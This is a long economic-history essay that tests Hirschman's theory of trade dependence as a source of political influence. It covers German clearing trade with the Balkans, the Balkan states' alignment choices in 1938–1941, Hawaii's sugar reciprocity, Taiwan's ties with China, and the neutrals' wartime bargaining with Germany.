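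Neal looked at the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. With 1929 as 100, Hungary's terms of trade with Germany rose from 90 in 1933 to 102 in 1937, and Romania's rose from 56 to 77. Both countries therefore seem to have been getting a better deal from Germany than they had at the bottom of the Depression. But Germany may not have paid more than another buyer would have, because food prices were recovering elsewhere too.

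A more basic problem is that Neal's figures also contradict each other. If Hungary's terms of trade with Germany improve, Germany's terms with Hungary should worsen to match, apart from differences in freight costs and in the goods covered. Hungary's 102 for 1937 implies about 98 for Germany, but Neal reports 54. Romania's 77 implies about 130 for Germany, but he reports 43. Together, the Romanian and German figures suggest that both countries were trading with each other on much worse terms than in 1929, which is nearly impossible. Neal himself warned that blocked marks made the terms of trade hard to measure. The figures are too unreliable to be strong evidence for either side of the dispute.

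The better evidence for Neal's side is that the partner governments could bargain. Romania wanted to sell its oil for hard currency and didn't sign a clearing agreement until March 1935. In 1937 it fixed the mark at 38 to 39 lei, down from 55, which made German goods much cheaper for Romanians. Yugoslavia also let the clearing mark lose value. Bulgaria kept its rate at 32.50 leva for ten years, which suited its exporters.

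Germany also paid for most of what it imported. Between 1934 and 1938 it bought goods worth 2,557 million marks from the five countries and Turkey, and sent them goods worth 2,358 million, about 92% as much. It ran deficits with the group every year until 1937 and a surplus in 1938. Bulgaria did worse than the others, receiving goods worth only about 80% of what it sent, though some of the difference went towards old debts. These percentages depend on the prices both sides charged, so they would not reflect any exploitation through overpriced German machines.

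### Ritschl's evidence from the secret balances

In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (2001), Ritschl used secret German government records to test the exploitation argument, which he attributed to Hirschman and Child. The government stopped publishing a full balance of payments after 1935, but its statisticians kept compiling one for official use. Their files include foreign exchange balances with each of 35 countries for 1938 to 1940, which show how much Germany paid and received. Ritschl defined exploitation as Germany's ability to obtain real resources through the clearing accounts. If clearing worked this way, Germany should have run large and growing deficits with its small partners, receiving goods without paying for them.

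Ritschl found that trade policy alone had only a small effect of this kind. Steadily growing deficits became clear only after German troops had occupied a country. According to figures in his earlier study, Germany paid out more foreign exchange than it received in its dealings with each southeastern country in 1940. Its main gain that year came from defeated France, which supplied about 1.4 billion marks.

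The secret balances for individual countries begin in 1938, after the largest peacetime increases in clearing debt. The figures for earlier years are only totals for all of Germany's clearing partners. The debt reached 322 million marks at the end of 1934 and 433 million at the end of 1935, then fell to 244 million by the end of 1937. Ritschl called the debt forced borrowing from weaker trading partners, but found that it appreciably relieved Germany's currency shortage only in the first two years. At 5% interest, Germany would have avoided paying about 22 million marks a year on the peak debt, spread across all its partners. When it annexed Austria, Germany seized enough gold and foreign currency to cover a gap of about 1 billion marks in 1938 alone.

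Ritschl also questioned how far Nazi policy had created the region's dependence. He attributed part of the earlier dependence to the collapse of southeastern Europe's trade with the Soviet Union. When a country loses one trading partner, the others' shares rise even if they buy nothing more. For example, if a country sells goods worth 30 million marks to Germany, 20 million to the Soviet Union and 50 million to everyone else, then loses the Soviet market without replacing it, Germany's share rises from 30% to 37.5%.

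After adjusting his figures, Ritschl found a regional pattern of trade similar to that of 1913. Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin had found in 1995 that the group of countries trading through Germany's clearing system contributed to the breakdown of world trade, but that the system didn't redirect much trade towards Germany. These findings make it harder to credit Schacht with designing the region's dependence. They are a weaker objection to Hirschman, who didn't think such dependence had to be designed.

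Ritschl's test can detect goods that Germany never paid for, but not goods for which it paid too little. If Germany had charged twice the normal price for every tractor, the clearing accounts could still have balanced. The terms of trade should reveal such overcharging, but the figures for the 1930s are too poor to show it reliably. The evidence rules out massive unpaid extraction from the region as a whole before the war, but it does not establish how the two sides divided the gains from trade.

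### Why high prices don't refute Hirschman

The dispute about exploitation is mostly about income, but Hirschman's theory is about power, and he argued that a larger gain from trade meant greater dependence. If Germany paid 7 marks more than anyone else for 100 kilograms of lard, Yugoslav producers stood to lose at least 7 marks per 100 kilograms in a quarrel between their government and Germany. Neal's evidence that Germany's partners gained is therefore compatible with Hirschman's theory, and directly supports it where the gains came from unusually good prices.

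Generous prices also weaken Wagner's objection that a dominant state may already have used its bargaining strength to get better terms of trade. If Germany was paying more than it had to, it could ask for political concessions in return.

The blocked balances gave Germany a second source of influence, because its creditors could recover their money only by continuing to buy German goods. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argued that leaving the system became more expensive as a country's unspent marks accumulated. Suppose a country earned 10 million marks a year more from Germany than it could elsewhere, and had 40 million marks in Berlin. A complete break would cost it 10 million marks a year and immediately put the 40 million at risk.

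A government could reduce this risk without ending the trade. Germany's clearing debt to Yugoslavia fell from 465 million dinars in March 1936 to 177 million in December 1937, but was back to 400 million a year later. Yugoslavia could not so easily replace Germany as a customer, so the prospect of losing future sales probably gave Germany more lasting influence than the debt did.

### Extraction during the war

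Once Germany controlled countries by force, it used clearing to take their goods without paying. By the end of 1944 Germany owed almost 30 billion marks in clearing debts, nearly seventy times the 1935 figure. This total excludes much of what occupied countries paid to support German troops. Ritschl concluded that exploitation generally began with military occupation and was then massive. His results support Milward's finding that the German war economy drew mainly on western Europe.

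Bulgaria joined the Axis in 1941 and let German troops onto its territory, so its wartime losses didn't result from conquest. Germany failed to deliver many of the goods it had promised, while the Bulgarian central bank kept creating money to pay exporters. The bank's clearing claims on Germany grew from 1.8 billion leva in 1940 to 24 billion by September 1944. In the 1930s the new money had entered an economy with depressed prices, but during the war there were far too few German goods to absorb it, and wholesale prices more than doubled between 1939 and 1943.

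After subtracting German assets in Bulgaria, Asenova puts Bulgaria's unpaid claim on Germany at about 16 billion leva, or almost 500 million marks. The 1947 peace treaty cancelled the claim.

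## Why the Balkan states sided with or against the Axis, 1938–1941

By 1938 Germany was the largest customer of Bulgaria, Hungary, Yugoslavia, Greece and Romania, so on Hirschman's theory all five should have been reluctant to oppose it. In September 1940 Germany, Italy and Japan signed a military alliance, the Tripartite Pact, and Germany pressed its southeastern neighbours to join. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria joined. Yugoslavia signed too, but army officers overthrew its government two days later. Greece never joined, and fought first Italy and then Germany.

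| | German share of exports, 1938 | Territorial claims or fears | Exposure to force | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 63% | Wanted land from Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece | Soviet pressure; German troops in Romania from late 1940 | Joined 1 March 1941 |
| Hungary | 50% | Wanted land from Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia | Bordered Germany from March 1938 | Joined 20 November 1940 |
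| Yugoslavia | 50% | Feared Italian, Hungarian and Bulgarian claims | Bordered Germany and Italy | Signed 25 March 1941; coup 27 March |
| Greece | 43% | Feared Italian and Bulgarian claims | Italian troops in Albania from April 1939 | Rejected Italy's ultimatum 28 October 1940 |
| Romania | 36% | Feared Soviet, Hungarian and Bulgarian claims | Soviet army on its border | Joined 23 November 1940 |

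If trade decided whether the Balkan states joined the Axis, those that sold most to Germany should have joined first, and each should have moved closer to Germany as Germany's share of its trade rose. If territory and fear decided it, states should have joined when Germany could offer them land or protection, or when they lost hope of help from France.

The order in which the countries joined the Tripartite Pact was almost unrelated to their trade shares. Romania had the lowest share and joined three months before Bulgaria, which had the highest. Counting Greece, which never joined, as last, the rank correlation between export share and speed of joining is about 0.05, where 1 would mean that the more dependent country always joined earlier. This test is crude because it covers only five countries and none could join before the pact existed. But they could have joined the Anti-Comintern Pact,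 an earlier agreement between Germany and Japan against international communism. Hungary did so in February 1939, while Bulgaria stayed out until late 1941.

### Romania's treaty with Germany and the British guarantee

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Two days later Romania's envoy in London, Viorel Tilea, told the British government that Germany had given his country an ultimatum that would put its economy under German control. According to *Economic Ultimatum to Rumania*, a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, *The Times* reported that Germany wanted Romania to close its factories gradually and send all its grain, oil, timber and cattle to Germany in return for a guarantee of its borders. Romania's foreign minister, Grigore Gafencu, denied the story, and British dispatches quoted in a CIA file show him blaming Tilea's "excess of zeal". Quinlan, in *The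 Tilea affair*, found the episode still mysterious almost forty years later, but Tilea's warning helped bring about a sudden change in British policy.

Romania signed an economic treaty with Germany on 23 March 1939. Gross (2010), in *Imperial Institutions*, says it set up joint planning of Romania's farming, forestry and oil. Observers at the time disagreed about how much Romania had conceded. Time's *Foreign News Killing* called the country a German dependency, while JTA's *Reich Gets Few Concessions in Trade Pact with Rumania* reported only a slight extension of existing trade. The Spectator's *The Rumano-German Treaty* described the arrangement as a third, looser kind of German protectorate, after those over the Czechs and the Slovaks, and noted its "elastic possibilities". The Spectator's description seems the best, because the value of joint planning to Germany would depend on how much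 pressure it could put on Romania later.

The treaty didn't stop Romania from seeking protection elsewhere. On 13 April Britain and France promised to help Romania and Greece if anyone attacked them. According to *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, a French official told the American ambassador that Romania had looked like Germany's next victim after Prague, and that Italy's invasion of Albania had prompted the promise to Greece.

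Romania took care to promise nothing in return for the British and French guarantee. Ţurcanu (2025) recounts in *De ce şi cum a respins guvernul român iniţiativele aliaţilor occidentali* that Britain had wanted Poland, Romania, France and Britain to agree to defend one another, but King Carol II and Gafencu insisted on a one-sided guarantee. Gafencu then assured the German envoy that it was aimed only at Romania's other neighbours, and said he would be delighted to have a German guarantee as well. When France proposed military talks on how to carry out its promise, he agreed only to an unofficial visit by a retired general.

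Romania was hedging, possibly because of its trade with Germany. In the Romanian documents that Ţurcanu quotes, however, the stated reason is that the government didn't want to provoke a powerful neighbour by appearing to help encircle it. The documents don't mention losing Germany as a customer, but they concern a military guarantee and would naturally focus on military dangers. Gross quotes a Romanian minister who told the German envoy that Romania's interest required it to "lean economically on Germany", though the minister had obvious reasons to say this to a German diplomat.

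### Britain and France as alternative buyers

The rulers of these countries understood the danger of relying on one customer. Gross notes that after the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, the kings of Romania and Bulgaria and the regent of Yugoslavia went to London to ask for aid and new markets. They had little success. That year Britain hesitated even to double its quota for Hungarian Christmas turkeys, according to the historian Ivan Berend in Schönfeld (1997), *Germany and Southeastern Europe*. Garlicka (1993) found in *Polityka brytyjska na Bałkanach w dobie kryzysu czechosłowackiego na przykładzie Grecji* that a British plan to help Greece failed partly because British merchants didn't want Greek goods.

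Britain bought 200,000 tons of Romanian wheat in the six months to February 1939, according to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates. In May the British government promised to buy another 200,000 tons from the next harvest, but only "if available at world prices" (Hansard, 1939). Germany often paid more, so Romanian farmers had little reason to sell to Britain at that price.

Britain also offered credit, agreeing in July to guarantee about £5 million of purchases by Romania and just over £2 million by Greece, as Papers Past's *Export Credits* reports. These guarantees helped the two countries buy British goods, which might reduce their need for German machinery. They did not create buyers for Romanian grain or Greek tobacco, and the borrowers would eventually need to earn pounds to repay the money. The guarantees totalled about £7 million, while Germany's purchases from the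 five countries in 1938 alone were worth roughly £44 million at the official exchange rate.

After war broke out in September 1939, Britain and France became more willing to buy for strategic reasons. They planned to buy Yugoslav copper that would otherwise go to Germany, and to make the offer more attractive by also buying Yugoslavia's entire export crop of prunes, according to Time's *Economic Front New Tentacles*. By March 1940 a British minister was telling Parliament that price was "not necessarily the deciding factor" in buying Balkan animal feed (Hansard, 1940). In April the government announced a state-funded company, the English Commercial Corporation, to trade with the five countries and Turkey. The Spectator's *Trade with the Balkans* (1940) noted that Britain had an advantage because Germany paid only in marks. France surrendered about two months after the company's planned registration,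 which left it hardly any time to compete.

### The fall of France and the new borders

Hungary had lost about two-thirds of its territory after the First World War, and its governments wanted the land back. In November 1938 Germany and Italy gave Hungary part of Czechoslovakia in the First Vienna Award. Hungary took the Czechoslovak region of Ruthenia in March 1939 and received northern Transylvania from Romania in the Second Vienna Award of 30 August 1940. It joined the Tripartite Pact less than three months later.

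About half of Hungary's trade was with Germany by then, so either trade dependence or the desire for territory could explain its alignment. Holger Fischer, in Schönfeld's volume, argues that the desire for territory came first and increased the dependence. To win German support for its claims, Hungary exceeded its delivery targets, raised its output and exports of oil and bauxite, and cut consumption at home. If he is right, Hungary's heavy trade with Germany was partly a result of its alignment. Fischer also quotes the historian Bernd-Jürgen Wendt, who thought Germany had deliberately created the region's dependence and that this gradually took away its governments' sovereignty. The two views are compatible, since a government can choose a course freely and then find it hard to change. But Wendt's view doesn't explain why Hungary aligned with Germany sooner and more closely than Bulgaria,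 which depended on Germany more.

Romania lost about 100,000 square kilometres of territory and 4 million people in the summer of 1940. On 26 June, four days after France signed an armistice with Germany, the Soviet Union gave Romania twenty-four hours to cede Bessarabia and northern Bukovina. Germany's envoy advised King Carol to submit, and he did, as Country Studies' *World War II* recounts. Romania renounced the British guarantee on 1 July, then lost northern Transylvania to Hungary and southern Dobruja to Bulgaria.

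Romania joined Germany's alliance even though Germany had supported all these losses. Fear explains this better than a theory based only on offers of land, which would predict that Romania would turn against Germany. France could no longer help, and only Germany could protect what remained of Romania from the Soviet Union. Germany and Italy guaranteed Romania's new borders as part of the Second Vienna Award. Romanian leaders could also hope that Germany would one day help them recover Bessarabia. Romania kept its British guarantee for more than a year while trading heavily with Germany, but gave it up within nine days of the French armistice.

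Neither trade nor offers of land easily explains Bulgaria's policy. Germans supplied and trained its army, and it wanted back the land it had lost in two earlier wars. Yet King Boris III refused to commit himself, as Richard Crampton describes in the Schönfeld volume. He remained uncommitted after September 1940, when Bulgaria gained southern Dobruja through the Treaty of Craiova with German support. Soon afterwards he turned down Mussolini's offer of most of Macedonia in exchange for help attacking Greece.

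Boris changed his mind about joining the Axis because of Soviet and German military pressure. In late 1940 the Soviet Union proposed a non-aggression pact with Bulgaria, and Germany told him that the Soviets had also secretly discussed putting bases there. Soviet bases in the Baltic states had led to annexation within a year. Germany then decided to rescue Italy's failing attack on Greece, and the easiest route for its troops in Romania ran through Bulgaria. They would come whether or not Boris agreed. Bulgaria joined the Axis on 1 March 1941 and soon occupied most of Yugoslav Macedonia and western Thrace. These gains made joining more attractive, but Boris had turned down Macedonia earlier, when he could still stay out.

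### Yugoslavia and Greece as hard cases

Yugoslavia sold half its exports to Germany in 1938 but avoided a formal alliance for more than two years. *Economic Relations between the Third Reich and Yugoslavia, 1933-1941*, a Cambridge thesis, concludes that German economic policy there failed, and that Yugoslavia could make its own political choices until outside events, especially the fall of France, reduced its options. By March 1941, Germany, Italy or one of their allies stood on every Yugoslav border except the Greek one.

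Yugoslavia signed the pact on 25 March on unusually good terms. Germany promised to respect Yugoslavia's territory and not to ask for military help, and secretly agreed that Yugoslavia could have the Greek port of Salonika. On 27 March officers led by General Dušan Simović seized power, while crowds in Belgrade demonstrated against the pact. Dragan Simeunović, in Schönfeld's volume, says that British intelligence planned and carried out the coup, but other historians give the Yugoslav officers the main role.

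Neither trade nor the military threat changed in those two days, so neither can explain the reversal. Different people had taken power, and they were willing to risk more. Fear could still explain the original signature. Trade could too in principle, although trade alone had failed to produce one earlier. Even the new government tried to avoid war by assuring Germany that it would respect existing treaties. Hitler ordered an attack anyway, which began on 6 April, and Yugoslavia surrendered on 17 April.

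Greece's war with the Axis is weak evidence against the trade explanation, though it seems to be the strongest case because Greece sold 43% of its exports to Germany. Italy, which bought much less from Greece, attacked it in October 1940, and Greece stayed at peace with Germany until the German invasion of 6 April 1941. Greek resistance to Italy shows that a country will fight an invader, which Hirschman never denied, but it shows little about whether Greece would have chosen to defy its main customer.

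Greece's trade agreement with Britain early in the war is a better test of the theory. It restricted exports of olive oil and chrome to Germany, and Germany pressed Greece hard to cancel it, according to a British government paper reproduced by History Commons. Greece was acting against its largest customer, and one likely reason is that much of its grain and fuel came by sea, where the British navy could stop them. Germany's share of Greek exports does not measure this dependence on seaborne imports, which may have been more dangerous to Greece than its dependence on the German market.

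Military fear appears to explain the other decision. In January 1941 the Greek leader, Ioannis Metaxas, declined a small British land force because he thought it would provoke Germany but be too weak to stop it. After his death that month, his successor accepted a larger one. The Greeks were weighing the number of British troops against the chance of a German attack, and lost export sales had little influence on their choice.

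### Whether trade had already done its work

Defenders of the trade explanation can reply that 1940 is the wrong year to examine. By then these countries were weak and isolated, perhaps partly because of trade. Gross, who makes the best case for this, argues that dependence on Germany gradually drew Yugoslavia and Romania out of the French alliance system and into neutrality. In 1937 the Yugoslav prime minister, Milan Stojadinović, vetoed limits on trade with Germany because that trade mattered too much to the economy. He also rejected British, French and Czechoslovak plans for an economic federation along the Danube, and resisted French attempts to tie Yugoslavia more closely to France's security arrangements.

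The Little Entente and the Balkan Entente both weakened. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia had formed the first to contain Hungary, and Greece, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia had formed the second, mainly to contain Bulgaria. Neither alliance required its members to fight Germany, but France hoped to build on them. Philip Hepburn considers Yugoslavia's turn away from France the key to isolating Austria and Czechoslovakia.

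Trade with Germany could also have limited rearmament. Suppose a country exports goods worth £20 million a year and needs £9 million in freely usable currency for cotton, rubber and debt payments. If a quarter of its exports go to Germany for marks that it can spend only there, it has £6 million left for British or French aircraft. If half go to Germany, it has £1 million left. This assumes that another buyer would have paid freely usable currency for the extra goods. In the 1930s there may have been no other buyer, in which case selling to Germany didn't reduce the money available for British aircraft. Germany's conquest of the Czech lands also cut off a major source of weapons, the factories that had armed Romania and Yugoslavia.

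The timing also fits this reply poorly. Simeunović dates Yugoslavia's move towards Germany to 1933, when Germany was taking only about a tenth of Yugoslav exports and a year before the two countries signed their main trade agreement. Yugoslav leaders had other reasons for the move. Hepburn notes that some openly said a German takeover of Austria would benefit their country, and Gross describes Stojadinović as an admirer of fascist government. In 1936 Germany reoccupied the Rhineland, which made it much harder for France to help its eastern allies by attacking Germany from the west.

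Trade probably helped keep Yugoslavia and Romania neutral. Stojadinović's veto is direct evidence of this, and it is easier to keep a country out of an alliance than to make it join one. Gross himself finds that German negotiators could not draw either country into a binding diplomatic relationship in the 1930s. Their neutrality would have mattered most in 1938, when a firm alliance around Czechoslovakia might still have made Hitler hesitate. But Britain and France also gave way at Munich, though they depended on German trade far less than Yugoslavia did.

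## How trade creates domestic groups that favour the dominant partner

People who earn their living from trade with a dominant power can keep their government friendly to that power even if it never makes a threat. When Milan Stojadinović vetoed limits on Yugoslavia's trade with Germany in 1937, he may have feared losing the German market. He may also have been answering to Yugoslavs who depended on that market for their living and wanted good relations. German firms that bought Russian gas and Finnish exporters to the Soviet Union formed similar groups.

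Hirschman noted that some groups in every country have more political weight than others, so a foreign government seeking influence would try to trade with those groups in particular.

A small group can get its way even when the country as a whole would lose. Suppose an alliance against the dominant power would give 5 million people extra safety worth $20 a year to each, or $100 million in total. It would also damage relations enough to cost 1,000 exporters $50,000 a year each, or $50 million in total. The country would gain from the alliance, but each exporter has 2,500 times as much at stake as an ordinary citizen and so has much more reason to pay for lobbyists and donate to parties.

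Abdelal and Kirshner describe how trade can lead a state to redefine its interests. In their account, certain firms and regions grow richer from trade with a large partner and gain influence over parties and ministries. Ministers may eventually believe that closeness to the partner is good for the country, and then an outside observer would find neither a threat nor a reluctant concession. Trade could also shift policy towards the partner without changing anyone's mind. If planters who already favour the partner go from earning a tenth of the country's income to half of it, policy may change because they have become more powerful.

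The best evidence that lobbying changed policy would be a case in which a government planned to build up its military or form an alliance, then dropped the plan after exporters objected, even though the military threat had not changed. Cabinet papers could show whether the objections influenced the decision. Without them, researchers can compare legislators of the same party to see whether those from exporting districts voted differently from the rest.

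### Hawaii and the sugar treaty

In 1875 the independent kingdom of Hawaii signed a reciprocity treaty with the United States that let Hawaiian sugar into the American market duty-free from the next year. A historian told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) that the sons and grandsons of American missionaries had pushed for this, so the group that gained most from the treaty existed before it. The treaty also barred Hawaii from leasing a port to any other power, which directly limited its ability to find another protector.

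La Croix and Grandy (1997), in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade*, argued that the ordinary working of the treaty steadily weakened Hawaii's bargaining position. Somerville, in a student journal, cites their figures for sugar exports to the United States:

| Year | Sugar exports to the United States |
|---|---|
| 1876 | 21 million pounds |
| 1883 | 114 million pounds |
| 1890 | 224.5 million pounds |

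Exports grew by about 18% a year. Planters had to clear land and build mills to produce this much, and those investments would lose much of their value without the American market. The sugar companies therefore needed a renewal of the treaty more than they had needed the original. Meanwhile, the United States became less willing to renew it. The treaty was becoming more expensive for the United States, which lost an estimated $2.5 million in tariff revenue in 1882, and by 1883 American groups were organising to change or end it.

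The United States wanted Pearl Harbor, and in 1873 the Hawaiian government offered it in return for a sugar treaty, then withdrew the offer because native Hawaiians opposed it. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Considering History* (2023), American business and military figures later lobbied Washington to press King Kalākaua to give up land there. Kalākaua resisted until July 1887, when an armed group backed by planters and businessmen forced him to accept the Bayonet Constitution. It took away most of his power and, as the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Annexation of Hawaii* explains, set property qualifications for voting. According to a Macmillan textbook, it gave planters control of the islands, although native Hawaiians and Asian labourers outnumbered them ten to one. Later that year the new government accepted a renewed treaty that gave the United States exclusive use of Pearl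 Harbor.

The events of 1887 are good evidence that Hawaii's sugar interest changed policy, because the government had refused to give up the harbour and agreed only after different people took control. But they took control by force, so the case shows little about what exporters can achieve by lobbying. Many of the sugar exporters were also American by birth or descent, so trade probably strengthened an existing attachment to the United States more than it created a new one.

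The McKinley Tariff of 1890 then removed the planters' advantage without closing the market to them. Under the treaty, American buyers paid a price high enough to cover the duty on other countries' sugar, and Hawaiian planters received that price without paying the duty. The new tariff let in raw sugar from every country duty-free, and Congress paid American growers a bounty of two cents a pound. The revenue loss of 1882 suggests that the Hawaiian advantage had been about 2.2 cents a pound, if exports that year were close to those of 1883. At that rate, it would have been worth about $4.9 million on the exports of 1890. The Macmillan textbook reports that the value of Hawaiian sugar exports fell from $13 million to $8 million within two years, a drop close to this estimate.

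Annexation would have made Hawaiian growers eligible for the bounty. In January 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani, who had tried to restore the monarchy's powers, and asked the United States to annex the islands. La Croix and Grandy concluded that the political economy of the treaty contributed significantly to the overthrow. Castle notes in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894* that some historians suspect the United States of using its tariffs to undermine the kingdom. A simpler explanation for the 1890 tariff is that Congress had surplus revenue, wanted cheaper sugar and gave little thought to Hawaii.

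Sugar was only one reason Hawaii lost its independence. The historian Julius Pratt argued in 1932 that many large planters had opposed annexation, because American law would stop them from importing Asian contract labourers. During the overthrow, about 160 American sailors and marines landed in Honolulu, which discouraged the queen from resisting. President Grover Cleveland then refused to annex the islands. A new American tariff in 1894 restored the plantations' prosperity, as Castle recounts, yet the leaders of the new Hawaiian republic still wanted annexation. They got it on 7 July 1898, during the Spanish-American War, when the United States needed a refuelling station for its fleet on the way to the Philippines, according to EBSCO. Trade had helped put people in power who would accept annexation, but when it happened depended on American politics and the war.

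### German fairs, chambers and scholarships in the Balkans

Between the wars, German organisations tried to build up friendly groups in southeastern Europe, where they had fewer natural allies than the United States had in Hawaii. Gross studied these efforts in Yugoslavia and Romania as a form of soft power, which means getting what one wants through attraction rather than coercion or payment. Many of the organisations were private, and their main aim was to sell German goods.

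The Leipzig trade fair had about 25 representatives between Budapest and Salonika. One official they needed to win over was Jasa Grgasevic, the director of Yugoslavia's trade museum, who strongly favoured France and spoke no German. In 1935 the fair paid for him to visit Leipzig. By December he was trade minister and had authorised an official Yugoslav exhibition, for which the fair offered cheap space in its best building. More than forty Yugoslav firms exhibited in 1937. Gross thinks the visit impressed Grgasevic, but it influenced only a minor decision about trade promotion.

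The German-Romanian chamber of commerce in Bucharest gave small merchants a more direct reason to value ties with Germany. Trade under the clearing agreements required licences that were hard to get, especially for firms outside the capital. Middlemen charged 2 to 12% of an order for their help, while the chamber's clearing office charged 1%. Half of the office's proceeds paid for advertising German products and the German economy.

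Artur Konradi, who led the local Nazi group, became the chamber's director in December 1934. He told its members that he would promote both countries' trade, but privately wanted the chamber to be a centre for Germans. He also tried to drive Jewish merchants out of the trade and replace them with ethnic Germans. This was close to the method Hirschman described, since Konradi was choosing who would profit from trade partly for political reasons. The German foreign ministry made him its trade attaché in Bucharest.

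German organisations also brought Balkan students to German universities and arranged work for them in banks, mines and engineering firms. France still attracted more students from the region in 1938, but their number had fallen by over 65% since early in the decade, while the number in Germany had fallen by less than 30%. By the Second World War, former exchange students held posts in Romania's economics ministry, the Croatian government's press bureau and the economic commission for occupied Serbia. The last two bodies existed only because Germany had conquered Yugoslavia, so posts in them are poor evidence that the exchanges changed Yugoslav policy before the war.

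Some of Germany's business contacts reached high office. Romania's foreign minister in 1938 was a founder of the German-Romanian chamber and a former ambassador to Germany. Ion Manolescu-Strunga, who had helped negotiate Romania's trade agreement, argued publicly that no other country could absorb its surpluses. But Gross finds that business opinion was divided in both countries, and doubts that a majority favoured economic cooperation with Germany. Many businessmen worried that dependence would limit their countries' growth, and nationalist newspapers attacked the trade agreements.

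The fair's history in Romania also suggests that politics sometimes came before the business ties. In 1935 Romania's export institute refused to organise an official exhibition at Leipzig, because it preferred to spend its money in countries that paid in hard currency. The next year, Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland made Romanians doubt the value of French protection. A few months later, in the summer of 1936, King Carol, who was jealous of his pro-French foreign minister, Nicolae Titulescu, dismissed him and began to favour Germany in economic policy. Gross says the better diplomatic relationship then helped the fair arrange a Romanian exhibition, which opened in 1937.

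In *Export Empire*, Gross writes that Germany became the Balkan states' diplomatic patron. The business networks probably made neutrality easier to defend at home, because ministers could point to exporters who benefited from it. Gross's evidence doesn't show that the networks caused the change, since Romania and Yugoslavia were losing confidence in France at the same time.

### Taiwan's business ties with mainland China

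Taiwan developed a much larger business interest in China, its dominant neighbour, but several Taiwanese governments still rejected China's political terms. From the late 1980s, Taiwanese companies moved factories to mainland China to use its cheaper labour, and hundreds of thousands of Taiwanese went to live there. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, openly courted these investors.

The political scientist Scott Kastner asked why this trade grew so quickly while relations between the two governments were often hostile. He argued that the answer depends on the strength of internationalist economic interests, the groups that profit from foreign trade and investment. A leader who relies on their support will try to protect commerce from political quarrels, while one with a different base can restrict trade with less political damage and has less reason to moderate policies that might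 endanger it.

In Taiwan, business could win concessions on investment rules without getting the government to soften its position on sovereignty. In 1996 President Lee Teng-hui limited large investments on the mainland because he feared that China would use them as leverage. Companies complained, and many evaded the limits by investing through other places. Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian, relaxed the limits in 2001, although his Democratic Progressive Party favoured a separate Taiwanese identity. Yet Lee described relations with China in 1999 as a special relationship between states, and Chen said in 2002 that there was one country on each side of the Taiwan Strait.

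After 2008, the policies of Taiwan's President Ma Ying-jeou were closer to what business wanted. His party, the Kuomintang, favours closer relations with mainland China, and he signed a major trade agreement with Beijing in 2010. Several prominent business leaders endorsed his formula for dealing with China before the 2012 election, which he won. But many voters distrusted these closer ties. In 2014 student protesters occupied the legislature to stop a further agreement on services, which never came into force. In 2016 Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency without accepting Ma's formula.

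Tsai won re-election in January 2020 with 57% of the vote. That year mainland China and Hong Kong bought about 44% of Taiwan's exports, a record share, which suggests that trade alone does not make voters accommodating. China's pressure on Hong Kong had frightened many Taiwanese in 2019, and this probably mattered more to them than their exporters' interests. The exporters were also partly protected, because Chinese factories needed Taiwanese chips and China would have hurt itself by refusing them.

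The mainland's share of Taiwan's exports has since fallen, to about 27% in 2025. The United States bought about 31% that year, largely because American companies wanted servers and chips for AI. The mainland's share of Taiwan's approved investment abroad fell even further, from more than 80% in 2010 to less than 10% in 2024. If Kastner's argument is right, these declines should leave Taiwanese leaders freer to confront China, since fewer companies at home would lose from a dispute.

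President Lai Ching-te proposed about $40 billion in extra defence spending in November 2025, but the opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, held it up into 2026, objecting to the cost and the lack of detail. Business lobbying could also have influenced them, but the record of the Kuomintang, one of those parties, points more to party rivalry and its view of China than to pressure from exporters. The Kuomintang and its allies had also blocked a large arms budget for years under Chen, when trade with the mainland was growing quickly. The party therefore resisted such spending both when the mainland's share of exports was rising and after it had fallen.

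## How wartime neutrals bargained with Nazi Germany

A dominant power can also depend on a weaker state, as China does on Taiwan for chips. Between 1939 and 1945, Germany needed goods from five much weaker neutral countries. Hirschman's influence effect should also give a small seller leverage over a large buyer that cannot buy elsewhere.

Germany could depend on goods that made up only a small part of its trade. By Allied estimates, it needed only 40,000 to 45,000 tons of chromium ore a year, while Sweden alone sent it more than 9 million tons of iron ore. But the steel in many weapons contained chromium. *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Turkey*, a 1998 US State Department study, cites an American forecast that losing chromium would cut the special steel available for German weapons from nearly 2.5 million tons to under 900,000.

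Each neutral also needed supplies of its own, often from both sides.

| | What Germany needed from it | What it needed | When the key supply stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Iron ore, ball bearings | German coal; Allied oil and rubber | Bearings in October 1944, ore in November |
| Switzerland | Credit, francs for gold, machinery, rail transit | German coal; food and materials from overseas | Arms in autumn 1944, coal transit to Italy in early 1945 |
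| Spain | Tungsten ore | German arms and machinery; Allied oil and grain | Reduced in May 1944, ended in August |
| Portugal | Tungsten ore | German steel and fertiliser; Allied oil, coal and wheat | 5 June 1944 |
| Turkey | Chromium ore | Weapons and spare parts from either side | 21 April 1944 |

### Swedish ore and German coal

Sweden had almost no coal of its own. In April 1940 Germany occupied Denmark and Norway, which cut Sweden off from its British suppliers, and nearly all its coal and coke then came from Germany. Sweden paid largely in iron ore. The Ashburton Guardian's *Trade Agreement* (1940) reported a deal for 1941 with a turnover of almost £118 million, which would make Sweden Germany's largest trading partner. Sweden kept the price of ore about the same, so it doesn't seem to have taken advantage of Germany's need for ore by charging more.

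Swedish ore supplied about 40% of Germany's iron in 1939 and 1940, and about 25% later, as Germany took over mines elsewhere. American officials calculated in 1942 that replacing the Swedish ore would require another 20 million tons of poorer German and French ore, 6 million tons of coal and 4 million tons of coke. Germany could probably have kept fighting without Sweden, but it would have needed much more mining and transport. The historian Gerhard Weinberg, cited in *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Sweden*, concluded that Sweden could not have stopped the war by cutting off the ore.

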